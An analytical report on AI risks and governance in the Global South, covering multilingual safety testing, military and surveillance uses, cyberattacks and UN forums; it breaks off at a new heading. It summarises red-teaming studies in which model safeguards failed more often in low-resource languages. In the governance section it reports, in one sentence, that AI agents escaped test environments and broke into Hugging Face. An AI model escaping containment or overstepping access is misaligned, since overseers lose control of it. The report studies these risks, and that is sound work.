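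Small local models suit narrow tasks. Nuru, an app that diagnoses crop diseases, works on a phone without an internet connection and was better than agricultural advisers at identifying a diseased leaf. It can't write a letter or teach mathematics, so a country would need many such tools, each with local data and someone to maintain it. Developers usually adapt small models from larger ones, so they still rely on foreign companies to publish the larger models. A few developers train their own from scratch, such as the African company Lelapa AI, which trained its model InkubaLM in five African languages.

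Countries can also share the cost of data centres. The World Bank considers open models running on shared regional computers a more practical goal than full independence. Participating countries would still have to import the chips, and they would depend on whichever country hosted the machines. Data centres need a lot of electricity and can raise its price for everyone else. In sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of rural schools still have no regular electricity supply.

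These remedies help little if an AI system fails and nobody remembers how to do the work without it. Cruces and colleagues gave participants a second exercise without AI and found that education still affected how well they performed. This suggests that people with less schooling, who gained the most from AI, could also lose the most when it is unavailable. Clinics and banks can prepare by keeping trained staff and written procedures, but paying for both the AI and the backup reduces the savings that made AI attractive.

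## Safety tests and recorded harms

Before AI companies release a powerful model, they test whether it will act against its instructions or help people do dangerous things. They run most of these tests in English, and the results affect whether they sell the model worldwide. A clinic in rural Malawi that adopts the model relies on tests designed for very different conditions.

### Testing in one place and using AI in another

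Many evaluations examine a model's answers separately from the people and equipment around it, and companies then assume that the results hold elsewhere. Ireri and colleagues call this a portability gap. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 40% of health facilities have reliable electricity, and there are 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

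The same AI system can do more harm where no doctor is available to check its advice. Suppose it overlooks one serious illness in 50, and a doctor catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. One serious illness in 500 then goes untreated. Without a doctor, the figure is one in 50, ten times as many. Failures can also spread, because a power cut may shut down a clinic's internet connection, its laboratory and the local phone network at once. Ireri and colleagues recommend designs that stay safe when nobody is supervising them.

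But the same shortages can make a flawed tool worth using. If the alternative is an overworked nurse who overlooks one serious illness in ten, patients are better off with the AI system. A fair test would compare the system with the care patients would otherwise get. Ireri and colleagues are also making a prediction. They don't describe a frontier model that passed its tests in California and then caused severe harm in Africa.

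An older and narrower AI system, which detects diabetic eye disease, did run into this problem. In 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues at Google followed it into 11 clinics in Thailand. In the laboratory it had performed as well as specialists, but in the clinics it rejected 21% of images as too poor to grade, often because nurses had to take them in badly lit rooms. Slow internet connections caused further delays. The system failed safely, by giving no result, but some patients then had to travel to a specialist unnecessarily. In India, by contrast, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for the same disease, according to the United Nations panel on AI, which credits an existing care network with making sure patients were then treated.

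The malaria eradication programme is Ireri and colleagues' main historical example of a strategy that failed outside the settings where it first worked. After insecticide spraying succeeded in a few places, planners aimed for eradication almost everywhere, even where trying only to reduce cases might have worked better. But according to a history of the programme that Ireri and colleagues quote, it was obvious from the start that "nobody knew how to deal with the ...". The planners left most of sub-Saharan Africa out of the programme after pilot projects there failed to stop transmission, so their mistake was not a lack of testing. The closest equivalent today might be a company that withholds a useful AI tool from Africa because it hasn't tested it there, which would cause a different kind of harm.

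### Which risks to test for

Nobody can test every use of AI in every country, so Ireri and colleagues put severe AI risks first. Their definition covers only sudden harm, because slower harm gives a government time to respond. It also uses the "but-for" test from liability law to exclude disasters that would have crossed their threshold even without frontier AI. They want testers to concentrate on cases where fixing the AI system would prevent the disaster.

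The but-for test can give odd results when combined with a threshold. With a threshold of 2,000 deaths, an epidemic that would have killed 1,500 people but kills 2,500 because of bad AI advice counts as a severe AI risk. An epidemic that would have killed 2,500 but kills 5,000 for the same reason does not, although the bad advice caused more deaths in that case. Counting only the additional deaths would avoid this problem.

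Ireri and colleagues also ask whether misaligned AI would be a different danger in Africa. They consider the mathematics of training, the design of the model and the data it learns from. The mathematics and the common designs are the same in Lagos and London. The data differ, but Ireri and colleagues argue that this only exposes flaws the model already had. For example, a model trained on hospital records might predict what doctors usually order instead of what patients need. Nobody may notice the difference in a hospital that can do every test, but it could be dangerous in a clinic with one working machine.

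There is a theoretical argument that Africa is more likely to reveal universal AI failures than to produce failures unique to the continent. This doesn't imply that the risk is equal everywhere. A flaw that exists in every copy of a model but mostly shows up in African clinics would still mostly hurt Africans. The argument also gives developers a selfish reason to test in Africa, because they might find flaws there that would later cause trouble in their home markets.

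### Unsafe answers in different languages

Researchers have measured the portability gap most thoroughly for language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes the early results. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 failed for less than 1% of harmful requests in English. In low-resource languages, which have little machine-readable text for training and testing AI, 79% of requests drew an unsafe answer in at least one of several languages. In Zulu, the worst single language, 53% did. In 2024, Yue Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users weren't trying to get it.

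Four papers report newer measurements. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four languages of Nigeria. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) covers Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to score the answers of six models, mostly small or old. Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour. *ROK-FORTRESS*, by Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), has the broadest comparison, with 81,900 answers from 13 models in ten languages.

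| Study | Requests per language, for each model | English or high-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruna | 14 | About 90% refused | Refused: Yoruba 55%, Igbo 50%, Hausa 40%, Igala 35% |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | 75 | 0% unsafe | 9.3% unsafe across five other languages, from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | 400 | Up to 69% refused; when models engaged with a request, up to 63% harmful | As few as 0% refused in Yoruba; when models engaged with a request, up to 50% harmful in Nigerian Pidgin |
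| Lee and colleagues | 630 | 22.2% unsafe | 24.5% unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese |

Faruna's figures suggest a serious gap, but they are the weakest evidence in the table. With 14 requests per language, one answer changes the rate by about seven percentage points. The English requests were also worded differently from the others. A program counted refusals by looking mainly for standard English phrases, so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B also depend on automated scoring, and zero unsafe answers out of 75 in English is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%.

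Lee and colleagues found only a very small average gap, which came from a few models. Unsafe answers were 17.4 percentage points more common in low-resource languages for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.4 points for a small version of the Korean model EXAONE and 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3. The average gap for the other ten models was about zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were very slightly safer in low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues write that all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but they also report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2.8 points worse in low-resource languages.

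The best new models have largely closed a safety gap that was enormous in 2023, at least in languages as widely used as Swahili and Bengali. Lee and colleagues didn't test Yoruba, Hausa or Igala. The 13 models also gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the requests even in high-resource languages, so a model that treats languages equally may still be unsafe.

A government that wants to depend less on foreign companies could avoid much of the safety gap between languages by comparing open models in its own languages before choosing one. The three models with wide gaps all have open weights, but so do DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and Llama 4, which were no less safe in the low-resource languages. Cost is an obstacle. Ireri and colleagues estimate that the computers needed to run the largest open models cost between $40,000 and $300,000 or more, even second-hand.

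### When a model seems safe because it doesn't understand

A model can appear safe in a language because it fails to understand the question. For this reason, Anyanwu and colleagues had their native speakers judge comprehension separately. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. Most of the other models also did poorly in Yoruba, and some refused almost nothing because they hadn't recognized the requests as harmful, or as requests at all.

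Suppose a model understands every English request and answers 20% of them harmfully. It understands 28% of Yoruba requests and answers half of those harmfully, so 14% of its Yoruba answers are harmful. The model looks safer in Yoruba even though it is two and a half times as likely to answer harmfully when it understands a Yoruba request. If the developer then improved the model's Yoruba without improving its safety training, the share of harmful answers could rise to 50%.

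This makes some older results hard to interpret, because a low rate of harmful answers may only have shown that a model was incompetent. Incompetence doesn't explain every difference, though. Attempts to get a harmful answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini succeeded 23 percentage points more often in Yoruba than in English, so it must have understood many of the Yoruba requests. English wasn't always safe either. Attempts on Aya 101 succeeded 60% of the time in English, the highest English rate among the six models.

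Anyanwu and colleagues wrote more than half of these 400 requests specifically about Nigerian situations, such as false election claims and insults against particular ethnic groups. In Nigerian Pidgin, the models did worst on stereotypes and discrimination, where 44% of attempts succeeded. A test of only translated American questions would have missed some of this. Companies also use separate programs to filter what users and models write, and some now cover more than a hundred languages. But *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that their training data are largely machine translations from English.

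### Wrong answers in health care

The United Nations panel reports that gaps in AI performance between dominant and underrepresented languages are not narrowing. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because refusing a dangerous request is a different skill from answering an ordinary one well. A model might refuse bomb-making requests as reliably in Swahili as in English and still give worse medical advice in Swahili.

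The United Nations panel's examples include machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The errors turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur. A patient would probably notice that "insecticides" was a mistake but might believe that "diabetes" was correct.

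In the Nigerian trial by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative after reading the AI model's comments, but more negative tests for urinary and sexually transmitted infections. Overall, they did not detect significantly more illness. Unnecessary tests do more harm where patients pay for their own care than in a rich hospital. A patient may have to choose between the test and the medicine, so advice that follows good practice elsewhere can leave her worse off.

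The larger Kenyan trial found no sign that its AI assistant harmed patients. All 16 clinics belonged to Penda Health, a private company in Nairobi that already kept electronic records. The result is reassuring about similar clinics, but it is much weaker evidence of safety in most African health facilities, which lack reliable power.

### Weapons in Libya, Sudan and Gaza

AI that worked as its users intended has also harmed people in poorer countries. In the best-known early case, United Nations experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating troops in 2020. The experts said these drones could attack without a data connection to an operator, an ability they called "fire, forget and find".

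It is well established that the drones were in Libya, but the experts didn't say whether they had operated autonomously or killed anyone, and AI's part in any death there is unknown. Many news reports nevertheless described the incident as the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted down people. The manufacturer said a person has to give the order to attack.

Both sides in Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, have used drones. One strike in September 2025 killed about 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher, and others have hit power stations and caused blackouts. The main dispute is about who supplied the drones, since the United Arab Emirates denies arming the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. There is little public evidence that AI chose the targets. People can fly most of these drones remotely or send them to fixed coordinates, so the war is mainly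 evidence of the harm cheap drones can do without much AI.

AI probably played a larger role in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published an investigation in which six Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that rate held for everyone on the list, the system marked as many as 3,700 people by mistake.

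The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that Lavender is a database for comparing intelligence sources, that it does not use AI to identify people as terrorists, and that analysts examine each target independently. It has been more open about a different system that recommends buildings to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that his forces had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that this system had produced 100 in a day.

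The Gaza health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, but nobody can say how many of these people would have lived if Israel had not used AI. Commanders decided which targets justified a strike and how many civilian deaths they would accept. Israel could have bombed Gaza heavily without AI, as other armies have bombed cities. But if human analysts had been unable to supply enough targets, AI could have increased the number of strikes considerably.

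These three cases are consistent with Singh and Vale's claim that people in the Global South suffer most from partly autonomous weapons. The war between Russia and Ukraine, neither of which belongs to the Global South, is a large exception. Both armies have used drones with AI guidance, which lets a drone continue towards its target after jamming cuts off the operator. Armed conflict seems to predict who is in danger from such weapons better than national income does.

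### Surveillance of dissidents

Uganda bought a network of cameras with facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei for a reported $126 million. Protests broke out in November 2020 after the police arrested the opposition candidate Bobi Wine, and security forces killed dozens of people. The police later acknowledged using the cameras to find suspects and made hundreds of arrests. It is unclear how many of those people the police found through facial recognition, since officers could also watch the recordings themselves or rely on informers.

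In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that Iran had installed facial recognition software at the entrance of a Tehran university to find women who were not wearing the hijab. The authorities also used drones to watch for them in public places. The use of this technology is better documented than its effect. Iranian police were punishing women over the hijab long before they had such software, and they also encourage the public to report offenders through an app.

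AI makes the most difference when a government wants to watch more people than its officers can follow. For individual dissidents, other technology is often more dangerous. Governments have used the Israeli spyware Pegasus, which doesn't need AI, to break into the phones of journalists and activists in Mexico, India and elsewhere and read their messages.

### Cyberattacks on public systems

In 2022, criminals attacked the computers of Costa Rica's finance ministry and more than twenty other public institutions. The president declared a national emergency, and a second attack soon afterwards forced the public health service to shut down its digital records. The attacks happened before ChatGPT existed, and they show that a cyberattack can badly harm a middle-income country even without AI.

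More recent attackers have used AI. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Chinese group had used Claude for nine months to attack Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and other important systems. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that someone had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican public agencies, including tax and voter records. The Israeli security company Gambit discovered the attack. Anthropic said it had stopped the activity and banned the accounts. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, which Gambit had listed among the victims, said they had found no breach.

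If Gambit's account is right, AI contributed more to the Mexican case than to any other case in this field that concerns poorer countries, because it let one person or a small group do work that would once have needed a skilled team. The agencies' computers already had the weaknesses. The theft exposed many people to fraud but is not known to have killed anyone or interrupted essential services.

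Defenders can use the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations its Mythos model so they could find flaws in common software before attackers did. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to the United Nations panel. Anyone who updates the browser benefits, wherever they live. But a published fix can also help attackers identify the flaw, so an agency that takes a year to install updates may be in more danger than before.

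### The United Nations panel's claim about vulnerability

In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel, an independent group of 40 experts, states that the Global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks" because it has limited resilience and capacity to reduce harm. Other writers are likely to treat this as an established finding because the panel represents scientists from every region.

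The evidence the panel cites doesn't support the claim. The only source for that sentence is a paper about SeeGULL Multilingual, a collection of stereotypes about people from different countries, which researchers use to check language models for bias. The collection doesn't measure whether a country could withstand a cyberattack or a wave of fraud. Later in the report, the panel repeats the claim and adds reliance on foreign software and gaps in data as reasons. There it cites an article on "AI colonialism", a paper on AI's use of water and a report on the supply of critical minerals. None of these is a study of how well countries withstand misuse.

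The General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's mandate, so the panel could not have relied on evidence from the wars in Libya, Sudan or Gaza. The panel also acknowledges that most evidence on AI's effects comes from high-income, English-speaking settings. That is a good reason to do more research in the Global South, but it also makes it hard to compare the region confidently with rich countries.

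The same report includes better evidence, an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Misuse on that scale is already a serious harm, but researchers would need to ask children in rich countries the same questions to show that it affects the Global South disproportionately.

The claim may well be true, because a country with few security specialists will probably take longer to restore its hospital computers, and a family without savings will suffer more from losing the same amount to fraud. But criminals often prefer rich victims. Ransomware gangs, which lock an organization's data and demand payment, name more victims in the United States than in any other country. Poorer countries could therefore suffer more from each attack but face fewer of them, and the panel gives no figures for either.

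### Harm that nobody records

Incident records can't yet show whether AI does more harm in the Global South than elsewhere. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, but most countries have no such rule. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that relies on news reports. A wrong diagnosis in a village clinic rarely makes the news, and the patient may never learn that AI was involved. Developers also can't see how people use open models after downloading them.

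Unequal reporting can make a country with more harm look safer than one with less. If one country has 40 serious incidents and half become public, while another has 100 and only one in twenty becomes public, the records will include 20 incidents from the first country and five from the second.

None of the recorded cases is a global catastrophe. Even the death tolls from all causes in the wars in Gaza and Sudan are far below the 2008 marker of 10 million deaths. None of the cases clearly qualifies as a severe AI risk under Ireri and colleagues' definition either. Gaza comes closest in scale, but the deaths might have reached the thousands without AI, and the reported targeting systems were specialized military software rather than frontier models.

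Poor reporting could hide a near miss, though not the deaths of 10 million people. A near miss might be an attack on a power grid that failed because of a typing error, or a faulty medical model that a nurse stopped using after a week. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because fatal crashes are too rare to reveal every danger, but no comparable system covers AI in most of the Global South.

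## Who takes part in AI governance

International rules on testing AI models and reporting accidents could fill some of these gaps, and many poorer countries want to help write them. Membership lists show which countries have a seat in the talks, and published texts give some evidence of whose proposals changed the rules, but neither can show whether a rule makes anyone safer.

### The count of 118 countries

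*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20 (both 2019), a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI (2022), the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–24), a statement by G7 ministers (2023), and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023) and in Seoul (2024).

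| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The choice of initiatives partly produced this result. The advisory body left out regional agreements and everything done through the UN, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which developing countries helped to write. It also reported that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, but one initiative was a G7 statement, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to them all. A country could count as a party just by endorsing principles that others had written, as Egypt did with the OECD's in 2021.

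The claim became broader as other organizations repeated it. In *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, correctly described the 118 countries as party to none of the seven initiatives. In a press release, however, it called them "absent from major AI governance discussions", and the United Nations panel on AI repeated that version in July 2026. The World Bank, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says more carefully that developing countries are underrepresented in initiatives outside the UN. But it also relies on the 2024 count, so its finding is not independent confirmation.

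The broader version of the claim was out of date within a week of the panel's report, which came out on 1 July. On 6 July, delegations from all but about 30 UN members, 163 countries in total, met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. The narrower version is also becoming outdated. Ten African countries helped to found a Chinese-led AI organization that month. Only six African countries had been party to any of the original seven initiatives, so at least four of the ten had been party to none.

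The older initiatives are still unbalanced, however. The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI, and the World Bank lists seven signatories from outside Europe: Canada, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Of these, only Mexico and Peru are middle-income countries. Several others, including Brazil, Cameroon and Ghana, observe the Council's work on AI but have not signed the convention.

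### Too little money to use a seat

Governments also need staff who can prepare proposals and enforce the agreements they make. In a World Bank survey, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. These are the regulators' own opinions, and agencies everywhere tend to say they need more money, but the gap is wide. According to the UN panel, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so diplomats from the rest may enter negotiations without an agreed position.

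A country's power to enforce its rules on foreign technology companies depends on the size of its market as well as its wealth. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer and privacy laws, and Meta said it might leave the Nigerian market. Rich countries also struggle to enforce their rules. The World Bank reports that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has still not paid a €20 million fine from Italy's data protection regulator.

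### The bodies now open to poorer countries

Poorer countries have more forums for discussing AI than they did in 2024, but none of the bodies in this table can stop a company from releasing a model.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | Assess evidence without recommending policies |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Hold discussions, which the co-chairs summarize |
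| AI summits (most recently New Delhi, February 2026) | Governments and companies that the host invites | Issue voluntary declarations |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including Kenya | Share methods and test models together |
| African Union AI strategy (July 2024) | 55 member states | Guide national policies |
| BRICS statement on AI (July 2025) | Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members | Set out a common position |
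| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 founding members and eight that joined soon afterwards | Organize cooperation and training |

The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Seventeen are listed under low- and middle-income countries, including two under China, although most of the world's people live in such countries. Eight are from Africa, close to its share of the world's population. Nationality is an imperfect guide to perspective, since the members listed under Senegal, Nigeria and Iran all teach at North American universities.

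The panel's July report was preliminary, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027. The panel gives every government the same account of the evidence, which is most useful to those that can't commission their own. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the panel also described in September how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

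The Global Dialogue is the most inclusive of the new bodies. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 UN members met in Geneva. But the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted delegations from 163, along with more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

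New Delhi was the first city in a developing country to host one of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The summits' main lasting result is probably the network of AI safety institutes, which governments proposed in Seoul. Kenya was the only founding member from Africa and the only one that was not a high-income country or group of countries. Its membership may have made a practical difference, since Swahili was one of the ten languages in which the institutes jointly tested models in 2025.

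The African Union's strategy and the Africa Declaration on AI, which 49 countries endorsed in Kigali in April 2025, could help African governments negotiate together, though neither binds them. UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to establish the panel and the Dialogue, so neither can be credited to the BRICS leaders' later call for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. The General Assembly created both a month after that call.

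### Rival offers from China and the United States

China has presented its new organization, WAICO, as a response to the Global South. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes Guterres as telling the launch event that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The founding members include Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries soon joined, but that the organization had yet to settle its leadership.

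At a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarize, some experts dismissed the World AI Cooperation Organization as mostly for show and said that few African countries had joined. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten African countries among the 29 founders, which is hard to reconcile with the second criticism. The first is more plausible. China's most concrete offer is 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), or about eight people per country per year if spread evenly over some 130 countries. The same experts suggested that China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models.

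The American alternative is the Pax Silica agreement on AI supply chains. In June 2026 it gained ten members, including Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, for a total of 24. The State Department has since offered funding for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. Many members mainly want reassurance that they will keep access to American models, which the June export controls had put in doubt.

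Countries can join both of these groups, as Kazakhstan has, and others might use the rivalry to get better terms. The danger is that each superpower writes the rules of its own group and poorer countries can only choose between the two sets of rules.

### The Global Fund on AI

The proposed Global Fund on AI is a useful case for tracing influence because documents record its history. The UN advisory body recommended a fund in September 2024. That same month, in the Global Digital Compact, governments asked Secretary-General Guterres for something weaker, a report on voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the report, which he delivered in July 2025. In New Delhi, he called for a $3 billion fund to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. In July 2026, the UN panel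 still described the fund as proposed. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo endorsed "a proposed capacity-building fund" at the General Assembly that September.

The idea for the fund remained in official texts for two years without becoming an institution that could pay for anything. Even if governments raised the full $3 billion, it would come to about $23 million for each of 130 countries, and the total would be 0.4% of what five American companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The fund is also weak evidence of Southern influence, because a group of experts proposed it and Southern governments supported it afterwards.

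There is better evidence that developing countries have influenced the agenda. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on building AI capacity, which China had drafted and more than 140 countries co-sponsored. In consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The gap in capacity between countries became one of the Dialogue's four themes and, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one of four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. The co-chairs called sustained investment in this area "essential" but did not say who should pay for it.

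Southern governments would probably have more influence if they wanted the same things. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five four years earlier, but the speakers disagreed about what to do:

- Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules.
- Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia".
- Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but feared that a few countries would use a slowdown to control access.
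- Argentina rejected regulation in advance and promised limited liability for companies that use AI agents.
- India emphasized each country's right to develop its own models.

In Shanghai that July, a former president of Mongolia had taken a position close to Nigeria's. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that governance is "not about regulating at the very beginning". Some of these governments want a larger role to prevent strict rules, so giving them more influence would not necessarily strengthen safety measures.

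### The charge that inclusion is symbolic

Three days before the Geneva Dialogue, two coalitions of civil society groups argued that the whole arrangement lacks legitimacy. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), object that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land and water without sharing the power or the benefits. They made five demands:

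1. End the extraction of Southern resources for AI.
2. Apply the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to AI.
3. Hold companies accountable for harm in their data and AI supply chains.
4. Govern data in a way that is fair to all countries.
5. Invest in publicly owned computing power for the whole world.

Comparing these demands with the co-chairs' four areas of agreement gives a rough measure of the groups' influence. Both lists include computing power and data, but many governments had also asked for help with those. The co-chairs' list omits corporate liability and differentiated responsibilities, which would impose costs on particular companies and countries.

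Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion from a more sympathetic starting point. They credit the co-chairs with seeking wide participation and note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But the UN has no legal power to turn the discussion into obligations, and the Dialogue largely left out the use of AI in war and domestic surveillance. They also question whether poorer countries always benefit from more AI. They think the UN should press for mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits on harms that researchers have already documented.

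The most important decisions seem to be made elsewhere. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and those companies make many choices about safeguards and release internally. The United States and China have negotiated a narrow bilateral agreement on AI incidents. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke, as did the Congolese foreign minister, who said that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

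Even so, Southern participation has more than symbolic value. Countries that attend learn what others intend and can find allies, and governments that had never discussed AI at the UN now have to decide what they think about it. The Dialogue has held only one session, and these benefits may lead to influence later. So far, though, there is little sign that a Southern proposal has changed what a frontier developer must do.

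### Evidence and testing first

One reply to the critics is that poorer countries need shared evidence and the ability to test AI before they can make much use of a stronger role in rule-making. A delegation can't judge whether a proposed safety limit is too weak if it can't check a company's claims. The UN panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that developing countries need help with evaluations, procurement standards and incident reporting. Urvashi Aneja, one of the Dialogue's critics, partly agrees. In Geneva she called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides in AI.

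Getting good evidence depends partly on power. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. A well-equipped institute in Nairobi could examine an open model but would need a company's permission to look inside a closed one, and only governments with authority over the developers can easily compel access. Waiting is also risky, since the panel warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments could reasonably build testing capacity and demand access at the same time.

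A related dispute is whether poorer countries are better served by one main forum or many. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* defends the present mixture of bodies and argues that consolidating them would be premature, because AI is changing fast and different problems need different responses. Large governments can use that flexibility more easily. In about six weeks of summer 2026, officials could attend a G7 summit in France, a Pax Silica summit in Washington, three UN gatherings in Geneva and the AI conference in Shanghai. A foreign ministry with two people working on technology would have to skip most of them. Even the UN's meetings are far from many of the people they concern. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organization in Nairobi, complained that too much of the discussion takes place in Geneva.

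### Whether governments speak for the most exposed

A government that takes part in AI governance doesn't necessarily represent the people most at risk. Uganda and Iran can send delegations to the Global Dialogue, but the protesters and women their authorities have watched with facial recognition cannot. A finance ministry may welcome a data centre that takes water from nearby farmers. Kenya is a member of the network of safety institutes, yet activists there went to the High Court in 2026 to argue that the rapid spread of AI without adequate safeguards threatens constitutional rights.

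Aneja and Gupta therefore want civil society to have a formal role in setting the Dialogue's priorities, with regular regional meetings to gather evidence. The World Bank recommends that governments pay for groups with little money to take part in making national rules. Both proposals would help, but organizations that can write a UN submission don't necessarily have close ties to cobalt miners or data workers. Civil society also competes with companies for policymakers' attention. A new ITU commission includes the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Togo alongside executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

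People sometimes have more influence over AI projects in their own country. In February 2024 a Chilean court revoked part of Google's permit for a $200 million data centre after residents objected to the water it would use during a long drought. Google later withdrew its original application and promised an air-cooled design. The residents had this influence because Google needed local permission to build, whereas a company that trains a dangerous model in another country does not need their permission.

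## Whether taking part reduces exposure

Poorer countries have occasionally had the same kind of power over an entire treaty as Chilean residents had over Google's data centre. AI governance is too new for us to know whether taking part in it makes anyone safer, but governments have negotiated for decades over the ozone layer, the climate, medicines, nuclear weapons and pandemics. In each case, we can compare what Southern countries wanted with what they got into the agreement, what other countries then delivered, and what would probably have happened anyway.

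### The ozone layer

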